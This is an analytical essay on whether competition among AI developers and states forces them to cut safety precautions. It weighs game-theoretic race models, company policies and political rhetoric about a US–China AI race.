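# Does competition force safety shortcuts, or is it a justification that can be chosen and reversed?

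## What the competition claim says and what would make it true

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, often say that their rivals leave them no room for more caution. The American AI company Anthropic lists the safety measures the whole industry would need in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its own rules on catastrophic risk, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." President Donald Trump wrote in his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the United States is "in a race with adversaries" and that, to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

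Both statements are forms of the competition claim, which is that rivals leave an actor no acceptable alternative to a safety shortcut or a looser rule. A safety shortcut means dropping, shortening or weakening a precaution that the actor had judged worthwhile. A firm that drops a test it has found to be useless is therefore not taking a safety shortcut.

If competition does force safety shortcuts, asking a single company to be more careful is close to pointless, and anyone who wants more caution has to go to regulators, treaty negotiators or the industry as a whole. If the claim is false, a company that blamed competition for dropping a precaution could have kept it and chose not to. The claim may also be true of a company one year and false the next, so a single answer for every case is likely to be wrong for some.

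### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

An actor that calls a shortcut unavoidable may mean that keeping the precaution was impossible, that it would have caused unacceptable losses, or that it was impossible unless others did the same.

Competition rarely makes a safety precaution literally impossible. It can happen, for example, when a firm has enough cash for six weeks and the test takes ten, because the firm cannot finish the test whatever it values. The claim that a precaution was impossible is also easy to refute, since it takes only one comparable firm that kept the precaution under the same pressure and stayed in business.

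Far more often, "cannot" means that the speaker finds the consequences unacceptable. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", and in the next sentence he gave his reason, which was that it would give China a competitive edge (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). That reason implies that a moratorium is possible but that Johnson thinks it would do too much harm. Anyone who argues this way should estimate at least roughly how large the loss would be and say who would bear it, since a loss that a company's shareholders find unacceptable may be quite acceptable to everybody else.

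An actor that believes it cannot be cautious alone would keep a precaution if its rivals did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single AI company can slow down without some input from regulators. By contrast, Reuters quotes Johnson as saying that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and that they should slow down if they want to. He and the company heads can both be right only if the companies can slow down together without government backing.

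Unlike the other two pleas, "impossible alone" also raises the question of what the speaker has done to get a common rule, if one would solve their problem.

### Cause, justification and excuse

Suppose a firm cuts a safety test from ten weeks to four just after a rival announces a launch date, and its managers say competition made them do it.

They may mean that competition caused the decision, and that the test would have run its full length if the rival had announced nothing. This is a factual claim about how the firm reached its decision. Minutes, emails and dates can settle it, as can the firm's conduct in years when nobody was close behind. But it doesn't establish that the decision was justified, because managers who panicked over a rival that never threatened them still acted because of competition.

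A justification is the stronger claim that cutting the test was right, all things considered. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument is also about the future, since Anthropic wrote in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen". Whether a justification is sound doesn't depend on the managers' motives. A firm may have cut the test to save money, thought of its rivals only when questioned later, and still have a good argument.

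Someone who offers an excuse admits that the shortcut was bad but asks for less blame, on the grounds that most people under the same pressure would have taken it. The strength of the excuse depends on how they came to be under that pressure. A firm has a weak excuse if it blames a launch date that was unrealistic when it promised it to investors.

Speakers shift between these claims, usually from cause to justification. They argue that a rival influenced a decision, which may well be true, and then treat that as proof that the decision was right.

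### Four links that all have to hold

Competition justifies a safety shortcut only if four conditions all hold. The precaution must require extra time or money, the delay must make whoever takes the precaution fall behind competitors, falling behind must do harm that outweighs the risk of the shortcut, and there must be no achievable joint arrangement that would spare everyone the choice. This breakdown is the reference's own. Evidence can bear on each condition separately, and the justification fails if any one of them does.

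Not every safety precaution puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have built a model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* says that in this model, a firm cannot use the same resources for both safety and moving faster. This describes researchers and computing power fairly well, since they can do only one job at a time, but it poorly describes a test that runs over a weekend while the sales team is still preparing the launch, or a safety feature for which customers pay extra.

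Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, suggests defining "safety" as what remains after removing everything that also helps a developer win, including by attracting paying customers. Safety in this narrow sense does compete with winning. But the definition excludes much of what engineers ordinarily call safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably.

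**Position.** How much position an actor loses by losing a month depends on the state of the race. Dafoe defines competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots an actor's probability of winning against the effort it invests in winning, measured at its current level of effort and with the rival's effort held fixed. The curve is flat if chance alone decides the contest. It is also flat for an actor so far ahead, or so far behind, that a little more effort changes nothing. When two rivals are level, it can be very steep. Two companies in the same market can therefore be under quite different pressure at the same time, so we learn little about either of them from the claim that "the industry is competitive."

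David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", relies on this link when he warns in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". But the size of the lead does not settle the matter, because a follower that learns from the leader's products may slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a version of the claim that allows some slowing. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, but no further.

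**Harm.** The harm from losing position has to be weighed against the harm a safety shortcut could cause, and people who make the competition claim tend to mention only one of these. Losing position hurts the company, but whether it hurts anyone else depends on who takes its place. If customers move to a rival whose product is as good and as carefully tested, the public loses nothing, and it is hard to see how the company's loss could outweigh a risk it imposed on strangers. The argument is much stronger if the likely winner is more reckless, or hostile.

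Hostility also affects what states do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a strategic model of when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the lagging state is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. So in the model, a state can be losing a real rivalry and still not take the risk.

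**Joint arrangements** include laws, treaties and industry standards with auditors, and sometimes exchanging information is enough. Whether competition is an argument against an arrangement depends on which rivals it would bind. An American law binds every company in the country, so only foreign competition could be an argument against it. In his order, Trump complains about fifty different state rules, a problem that a national standard would solve. He also demands that the standard be "minimally burdensome", which rests on the race with foreign adversaries and needs its own defence.

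An actor that rejects an arrangement its rivals would have accepted cannot later use the lack of one as an excuse. Few cases are that clear. Johnson, for example, rejected a transnational agency for AI but also said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, needed to "make commitments to one another".

### One market, two games

A simple example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how these links fit together. Its figures are invented.

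Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each must decide whether to run a safety test before release or skip it. If both test or both skip, they are level and each expects 50. If only one skips, it gets ahead and expects 70, while the firm that tested expects 30. If either firm skips, both bear a damage D, which is the same whether one or both skip. The two firms' results mirror each other, and one firm's are as follows.

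| This firm | Its rival | Result | If D = 10 | If D = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Skips | Tests | 70 − D | 60 | 40 |
| Tests | Skips | 30 − D | 20 | 0 |
| Skips | Skips | 50 − D | 40 | 20 |

When D is 10, a firm whose rival tests gets 60 by skipping and 50 by testing. If the rival skips, the firm gets 40 by skipping and 20 by testing. Skipping is better whatever the rival does, so both firms skip. Each ends up with 40 and no lead over the other, when each could have had 50 if both had tested.

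This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard names for the four payoffs. "Temptation" is what a player gets by defecting alone (here 60), "reward" what each gets if both cooperate (50), "punishment" what each gets if both defect (40) and "sucker" what a player gets by cooperating alone (20). Whenever the payoffs are in that order, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In early 1950, before the game had its name, two researchers, Flood and Dresher, persuaded a couple of colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times. According to the entry, the story about prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

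Even here, a firm can test. If it does so while its rival skips testing, it ends with 20 instead of 40. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether the firm can survive on 20.

If D rises to 30 and nothing else changes, the firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival tests, testing brings 50 and skipping 40, so the firm should test. If the rival skips, skipping brings 20 and testing 0, so the firm should skip. Game theorists call this an assurance game, better known as the stag hunt (*Assurance Game*, GameTheory.net). In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters who have lost sight of each other can each keep pursuing a deer, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for a hare, which one can catch alone. Each would rather have half a deer than a hare, but fears being the only one still after the deer and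 getting nothing.

With these numbers, testing is the better bet if the chance that the rival will test is higher than 20 divided by D. That threshold is two in three at D = 30. It falls to one in five at D = 100, because the firm has much more to gain if nobody skips testing. Below D = 20 the threshold is greater than one, so no amount of trust in the rival is enough.

The switch comes at D = 20 because a firm that skips alone gains 20 in position. This 20 is Dafoe's slope in this market for two firms that are level. A firm with a comfortable lead might gain only one point by skipping, and against a careful rival it should then test even if its own share of the damage is only 2. If skipping adds no speed, say because the test runs alongside other work, both firms stay at 50 before damage, whatever they do. Skipping against a careful rival then reduces a firm's 50 to 50 − D, and skipping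 against a careless one gains it nothing.

Either game can end as a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a problem of this kind as Anthropic's main justification for its 2026 policy change. That description fits both games, but they need different remedies. At D = 10 a promise to test does little by itself, since each firm does better by breaking it. The firms need a penalty, such as a fine of more than 20 for skipping, that makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. At D = 30 it may be enough for each firm to see that the other is testing, for example through a shared auditor. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation theory, notes that game theorists have usually modelled the provision of public goods as a prisoner's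 dilemma with many players, and calls for attention to assurance games as well. A policymaker who always assumes a prisoner's dilemma will demand enforcement where inspection would have been enough, or will give up because enforcement isn't achievable.

The example makes the questionable assumption that the second skipped test does no further damage. This is why skipping is best against a careless rival however large D becomes, since the damage will happen anyway. The inevitability claim, that a technology will be built whatever any one actor does and so restraint achieves nothing, rests on the same assumption. If each skipped test instead does its own damage of 30 to both firms, a firm with a careless rival gets 0 by testing and minus 10 by skipping. It should then test whatever its rival does, so it can no longer make the competition claim.

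D is only the damage that a firm bears or counts. Suppose a skipped test does harm worth 300 to the world. If the law makes each firm pay for a tenth of that, D is 30, and two firms that trust each other will test. If the law makes each pay for only a thirtieth, D is 10, and the same two firms will both skip the test, even with the same products and prize. Beliefs have the same effect as laws, because managers who think an accident is a third as likely will count a third of the damage. So the same market can force a shortcut or leave firms free to avoid it, with no change in how hard they compete.

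The two firms may also value D differently, say at 30 for the first and 10 for the second. The second firm will skip whatever its rival does. If the first expects this, it will skip too, since 20 is better than 0, and it can truthfully say that its rival left it no better choice. The second firm might say the same, but it would have skipped against even the most careful competitor, because skipping gains it 10 points.

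## The view that competition forces shortcuts

People who hold that competition forces shortcuts typically have in mind a firm that would gladly run its safety test but skips it only because it expects a careless rival to skip its own. They need not think that AI developers are greedy or indifferent. On their view, developers' motives make little difference, because a developer that puts safety first falls behind and then has little influence over what happens.

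The most obvious loss from a late release is customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why a company may find it hard to make up for the delay. A company with more users collects more prompts and corrections, which it can use to improve its model and attract still more users. A company with a better model than its rivals can also use it in-house to write the code for the next one. Customers find it hard to switch once they have arranged their work around one assistant and it has adapted to their habits. And because the cost of the most capable models is rising very fast, a market of a given size has room for fewer and fewer companies that build them.

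According to this view, a developer that slows down also loses staff and capital. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems join the companies that have them, and investors prefer to fund companies that are ahead. The slower developer then has less money for safety research, weaker models to do it on, and less influence when governments write rules.

A careful company may even do harm by stopping. Suppose five companies are building much the same technology, and the two most careful ones stop. The other three hire the people who leave and finish perhaps a few months later than they would have, so the less careful companies build all of the technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, describes how students who understand the case for existential risk ask why anyone is still building AI. It gives the usual answer as "if we don't build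 it, then they will".

This argument holds only if the remaining companies are more careless than the ones that stopped and would not slow down once the companies ahead of them were gone. It also applies only to leaving the race, not to smaller delays such as spending an extra month on a test. Several economists and AI researchers have used mathematical models to try to determine whether competition also forces smaller shortcuts, such as cutting that test short.

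### Why more teams and more knowledge can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by an equal amount. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't matter, because those teams never finish.

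A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure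 is above 1.

Extra teams are dangerous because of the n in this formula. A team's own precautions protect it only when it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams, while the benefit of a slightly higher score stays the same.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the others. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk, because they would seldom win otherwise and so have little to lose. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. It can therefore take full precautions if its lead is long, but takes none if the runner-up is level with it.

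Putting µ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row of the table, the risk of disaster is lowest when competitors have no information about progress. Two bitter rivals take full precautions without that information, but run a 42% risk of disaster once they can see each other's progress.

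However, extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

The finding about knowledge needs a qualification too. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which uses the same three levels of information, competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may start cutting corners when they learn that they are close. So whether it is safer for companies to publish their progress depends on how close they turn out to be.

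Two changes to the model's parameters always reduce the risk, and can reduce it substantially. The first is raising µ, which makes skill count for more and skimping on safety count for less. When µ is near 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The second is lowering enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A promise by developers to share extraordinary profits would have a similar effect, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* discusses the model in relation to such a promise.

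### Why fear of ruin may not help

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that people will be more cautious if they fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win.

In this model, each of N players chooses x, how loosely it restricts its technology. A looser technology is stronger in the contest between them. If any player's x crosses a danger threshold that nobody knows, everyone suffers the catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the loosest player. If there is no catastrophe, a player wins with a probability equal to its x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. Near 0 the contest is a lottery, and at very high values the strongest player is almost certain to win. Each player scores −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning.

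A player with a π of 0.1 would accept a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe only if it raised the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points.

Being stricter than the loosest rival does not reduce the risk, because that rival has already determined it, and it makes a player less likely to win. The stricter player therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches the rival. Any further loosening adds to the risk, and the player that values winning most is the last to stop for that reason. In equilibrium, all the players are equally loose, at the level set by the most reckless one.

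How loose the restrictions become depends mostly on α. When two players are level, one that loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning by about α/4 percentage points. At α = 3 that is 0.75 points, and our player would accept less than 0.1 points of added catastrophe risk to get it. At α = 30 it is 7.5 points, and the player would accept 0.75 points of added risk. In Polborn's example, where risk rises in proportion to looseness, his formula gives a risk in the safest equilibrium of about 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30. At 42%, each player's expected payoff is about −0.39, compared with close to 0.05 if both had kept to very tight restrictions.

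For any prize above zero, there is a value of α beyond which the only equilibrium is maximal recklessness. This result is the strongest support in any of these models for the view that good intentions don't help.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, recalled thinking, when he heard that a bomb might set off the ocean, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. In the model, this attitude corresponds to π = 0, and one player who holds it does not restrain two others who want the prize. Compton himself soon abandoned it and agreed to go ahead if the calculated risk was below about three in a million, a precision that Polborn calls pure fantasy.

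This result depends largely on the assumption that the loosest player alone determines the risk. If each developer's system added its own danger, a strict player would reduce the total risk somewhat even against a careless rival, much as in the two-firm example when each skipped test does its own damage. Polborn relaxes a different assumption, that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If the more dangerous technology also takes more investment, a high enough cost rules out the most extreme outcome, and players who care much less about winning may stay stricter than the rest.

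### Whether more rivals make things worse

In Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two players. With α at 30 and π at 0.1, it is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. When there are more players, loosening safety slightly is less likely to put one ahead of all the others, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it.

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors at the University of Chicago reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and that whatever a firm spends on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first cannot be spent on safety. In their model, when more firms share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe once it does.

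The formula from Armstrong and colleagues suggests why competition may lead firms to take safety shortcuts. If safety spending protects a firm mainly when it wins the race, a firm with nine rivals gains little from that spending, while speed helps it against all nine.

The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but when it is larger they expect to lose and race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from a similar puzzle. The standard theory of investment predicts that an investor facing extreme uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Waiting is only useful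 if it protects the investor, and a state that waits can still be ruined by its rival's failure.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita uses the model to explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race. In his explanation, common rules would relieve the pressure on them to give up safety. That is possible, but a company that only wanted to look responsible might also call for regulation.

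In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical size. Extra resources can make the result safer when there are few competitors, because firms have room to pursue both AGI and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A government that restricts computing power may therefore reduce the risk in a market with many firms and increase it in a market with few.

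The number of rivals has different effects in Polborn's two papers because they model different contests. In the earlier paper, every player has a product, and all share the danger created by the least careful one. In the later paper, firms race to be first and split a fixed pool. If AI companies merged until only two were left, risk would rise in the earlier model and fall in the later one, so it's hard to treat either result as a general rule about competition.

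### What happens without the main assumptions

In all these models, safety and speed draw on the same thing, whether score, strength or money, but a firm with a large enough advantage can have both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race in which somebody sets the price that firms pay for computing power. It finds that a large enough subsidy to a single firm makes arbitrarily high safety possible, because that firm can pay for precautions and still win. The conflict disappears if haste slows a developer down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) mention in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a hurried developer might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls its work.

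Their own model, written for the research institute RAND, is simple enough to use for testing the other assumptions. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below 0.5, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is less than c, they are in an assurance game, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game.

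With A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.3, the left side is 20, the same gain in position as in the two-firm example. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. But if the runner-up does better, with B at 60, the left side falls to 8, which is less than 10, and two cautious countries no longer have a reason to accelerate. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, and people disagree about that assumption. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of such a race could dominate the losers completely. RAND researchers, in a separate economic model of when an early lead becomes permanent, warn against overreacting to temporary leads.

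The lack of binding agreements matters less if the countries choose repeatedly. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Both countries promise to keep to the baseline, and each will accelerate permanently if the other breaks its promise. A country that cheats then has a head start for only one year, so it has a 10% chance of gaining 20, which is worth 2 on average. But cheating also guarantees a loss of 10 when AGI arrives. If both paces bring the same returns before then, cheating leaves the country worse off.

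Such a promise can hold without a court to enforce it, but only if each country can see what the other is doing. The promise also gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer. With these numbers, cheating is the better choice again once the chance of AGI within the year is above 50%.

According to UChicago Harris, in the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This makes it harder to cite such models as evidence that unilateral restraint only hands the lead to careless rivals. But a company's safety policy is not a convincing commitment if the company can drop it whenever it likes.

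Finally, firms may take risks because other people bear most of the damage. Choi and colleagues set a firm's profit from a safe release at 1 and its liability for an unsafe one at L. A firm that has no rivals and decides only once releases its product if the chance that the product is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L = 1 and 10% when L = 9.

Even if liability law makes two firms' joint interests match society's, the advantage of being first can still lead both to release too early. Sometimes each firm does so only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to "fear of missing out".

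They also find cases where competition instead makes firms release later than they would if they planned their releases together. If the two technologies are very similar and in-house tests reveal little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what goes wrong.

### Whether the payoffs describe the industry

Anyone can write down payoffs that make shortcuts the only rational choice, but the algebra cannot show that real companies face those payoffs. In the RAND model, the result depends on whether c is larger or smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B), and nobody has measured any of these quantities for AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* rejects the usual payoff table and has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom.

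Some of the assumptions also look odd. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts from a simple model of a safety race between two equally matched players, identifies the unrealistic assumptions that drive its result and removes some of them. This leaves a condition that holds only in some cases. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and his co-authors' model, one commenter objects that each lab chooses its safety level once and keeps it until the end, whereas a real lab might become much more careful when its leaders come to believe that their current work is dangerous. Another asks whether anything in the model is specific to AI, since it would fit bioengineering or a death ray just as well. A defender concedes that the model fits many problems but suspects that AI "would fit it more naturally than most".

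A more serious difficulty is that two of the model's numbers, enmity (e) and the value of winning, describe attitudes rather than facts about the market. If a company's leaders cut a test because they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, then e = 1 is their own judgement, and they can't use the model to check whether it is correct.

The modellers don't claim to have described the industry. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out and say that the simple version is enough for useful insights. Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that could change their result, including that both countries see the risks the same way and that nobody gains by coming second. They argue that a model with few parameters lets people who disagree compare strategies on the same terms, and separate the risks that come from the technology from those that come from incentives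 and that cooperation could remove. That is a good answer for a government that wants to know what it would have to change, but a company that cites such a model in its own defence would still have to give its values for A, B, x and c and their sources.

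## The view that competition is a chosen justification

Critics of the claim that competition forces safety shortcuts accept that AI companies have rivals, and that the United States and China distrust each other. They deny that these facts lead to any particular shortcut. Somebody still has to decide how much falling behind matters, how careless the rival is and which precaution to give up. The critics think people who cite competition decide these things to suit themselves and then blame their rivals for the result.

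### Who gains from talk of a race

One reason to suspect the claim is that people have used it to defend a variety of requests. At a 2018 US Senate hearing that followed a scandal over Facebook users' data, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones (*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in the AI policy publication Transformer). His notes for the hearing included a similar argument against breaking up Facebook (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful AI models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited competition with China to argue for looser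 copyright limits on training data.

Companies wanted fewer rules on privacy, safety tests and copyright, which otherwise have little in common. They may still be right, because a strong rival could be a reason to relax many rules at once. It is harder to explain why people cite the same rivalry to defend opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to stop China from reaching AGI first, and Anthropic favoured such limits. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, and Nvidia, which sells those chips, called the limits misguided. Both camps want to beat China but disagree about what winning would be, so saying "we are in a race" doesn't support either policy until the speaker defines winning.

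Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls one such policy the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters want a country to drop safety rules that slow its developers, win the race, and write new rules later from a position of strength. He says this assumes that the lead will last, that the rules slow innovation badly, and that racing without them makes the country safer on balance. These assumptions resemble the conditions about position, cost and harm that a company's justification has to meet, but they apply to a whole country.

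He thinks all three are false. Leads shrink within months because AI techniques spread quickly. Clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. A country that drops its safeguards exposes itself and everyone else to automated disinformation, bioweapons that are easier to make, and AI that nobody can control.

The point about innovation is the weakest. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with environmental rules. A factory that redesigns its process to cut pollution may also save fuel, but a ten-week test brings no similar saving to offset the delay. The point about short leads is stronger, but it weakens the competition argument more for governments than for companies. A three-month lead is worth little to a country that wants lasting military superiority, but it may be worth a great deal to a company that is about to raise money.

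In his view, many people accept the Regulation Sacrifice because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. He may be right, but the fact that someone benefits from a claim is only a reason to check it. Transformer acknowledges that some people who promote the race story sincerely believe it. The story also did not come from companies alone. A literature review by He and Heeks on an "AI cold war" between the two countries found that officials and policy commentators largely drove this way of talking because AI has both civilian and military uses. Critics of the race story have financial backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed two of the think tanks whose influence on Biden's China policy it describes.

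Conduct is usually better evidence of motive than who stands to gain. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, but that is only one person's impression. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite firmer evidence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which suggests to them that it has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Sacks could answer that making China depend on American chips is how to win the race. He would then have to show that the benefit of this dependence outweighs any lead the US loses through the sales.

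### How talk of a race can create one

Talk of a race can change what rivals do, even if it began as a sales pitch. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race, because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They thought the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

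Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and "in significant regards remains" one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI as such a race. He concedes that AI might one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

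Abiri seems to disagree, because he finds a similar attitude in Beijing. He cites Xi Jinping, who in 2018 told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. But the two critics are partly talking about different contests. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through the economy, and Transformer reports that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. A government can compete hard over chips, exports and factories without trying to reach superintelligence first. If an American company cites China as its reason for hurrying towards superintelligence, that reason holds only if China is racing to build it too.

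In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain how a mistaken belief in a race could produce one. When one country invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race, another sees a threat and invests too. The first country then takes the second's spending as proof that it was right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look like aggression to the other and both end up less secure.

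Talk of a race can also weaken people in the rival country who want more caution. In the summer of 2025, the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how such talk from the US could make Chinese developers less careful.

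People who defend the competition claim can reasonably reply that once rivals share a belief, it constrains them, however it began. In the version of the two-firm example where a skipped test costs each firm 30, suppose a firm thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will test. Testing is then worth 40 to it on average and skipping 36, so it tests. Now suppose a year of race talk lowers its estimate to 50%. Testing is then worth 25 and skipping 30, so it skips. If the rival has heard the same talk and reasons the same way, the firm's new pessimism is correct. Its managers can truthfully say that competition leaves them no better choice, even if the race started as a fiction.

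The reply works less well for people who spread the story, because they helped create the constraint they cite, like the firm that blames a launch date it promised its own investors. The reply also shows that the constraint can be reversed, since an auditor who convinced each firm that the other was testing would bring the estimate back up.

But critics who say that talk creates the race are assuming that the competitors would be careful if they trusted each other. If a skipped test does only 10 in damage to each firm, both firms skip it whatever they believe about each other, and race talk makes no difference. Some competitors may want the prize more than they fear the damage. Arbel and Tokson leave this open when they write that a race policy upsets the balance between safety and profit, either by putting real pressure on AI developers or by giving careless ones a "convenient alibi".

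### An earlier claim that there was no alternative

In the 1990s many governments said that globalisation left them no choice but to cut taxes, trim welfare and loosen labour rules, because investors would otherwise move their money to countries that had done so. This argument has the same form as the claim that competition forces safety shortcuts, with other countries as the rivals.

The political economists Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond examined this language in *Globalization, European Integration and the Discursive Construction of Economic Imperatives* (2002). They distinguished politicians who have come to believe that globalisation dictates policy from those who want the policy for other reasons and use globalisation as a convenient justification. Their main argument was that it may not matter which kind is in office, because governments that act as though capital will flee may bring about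 the results they predict, whether or not the prediction was true. For example, if every government cuts its tax on companies because it fears losing capital to the others, taxes fall everywhere, and each government can cite the others' cuts as proof that it had no choice.

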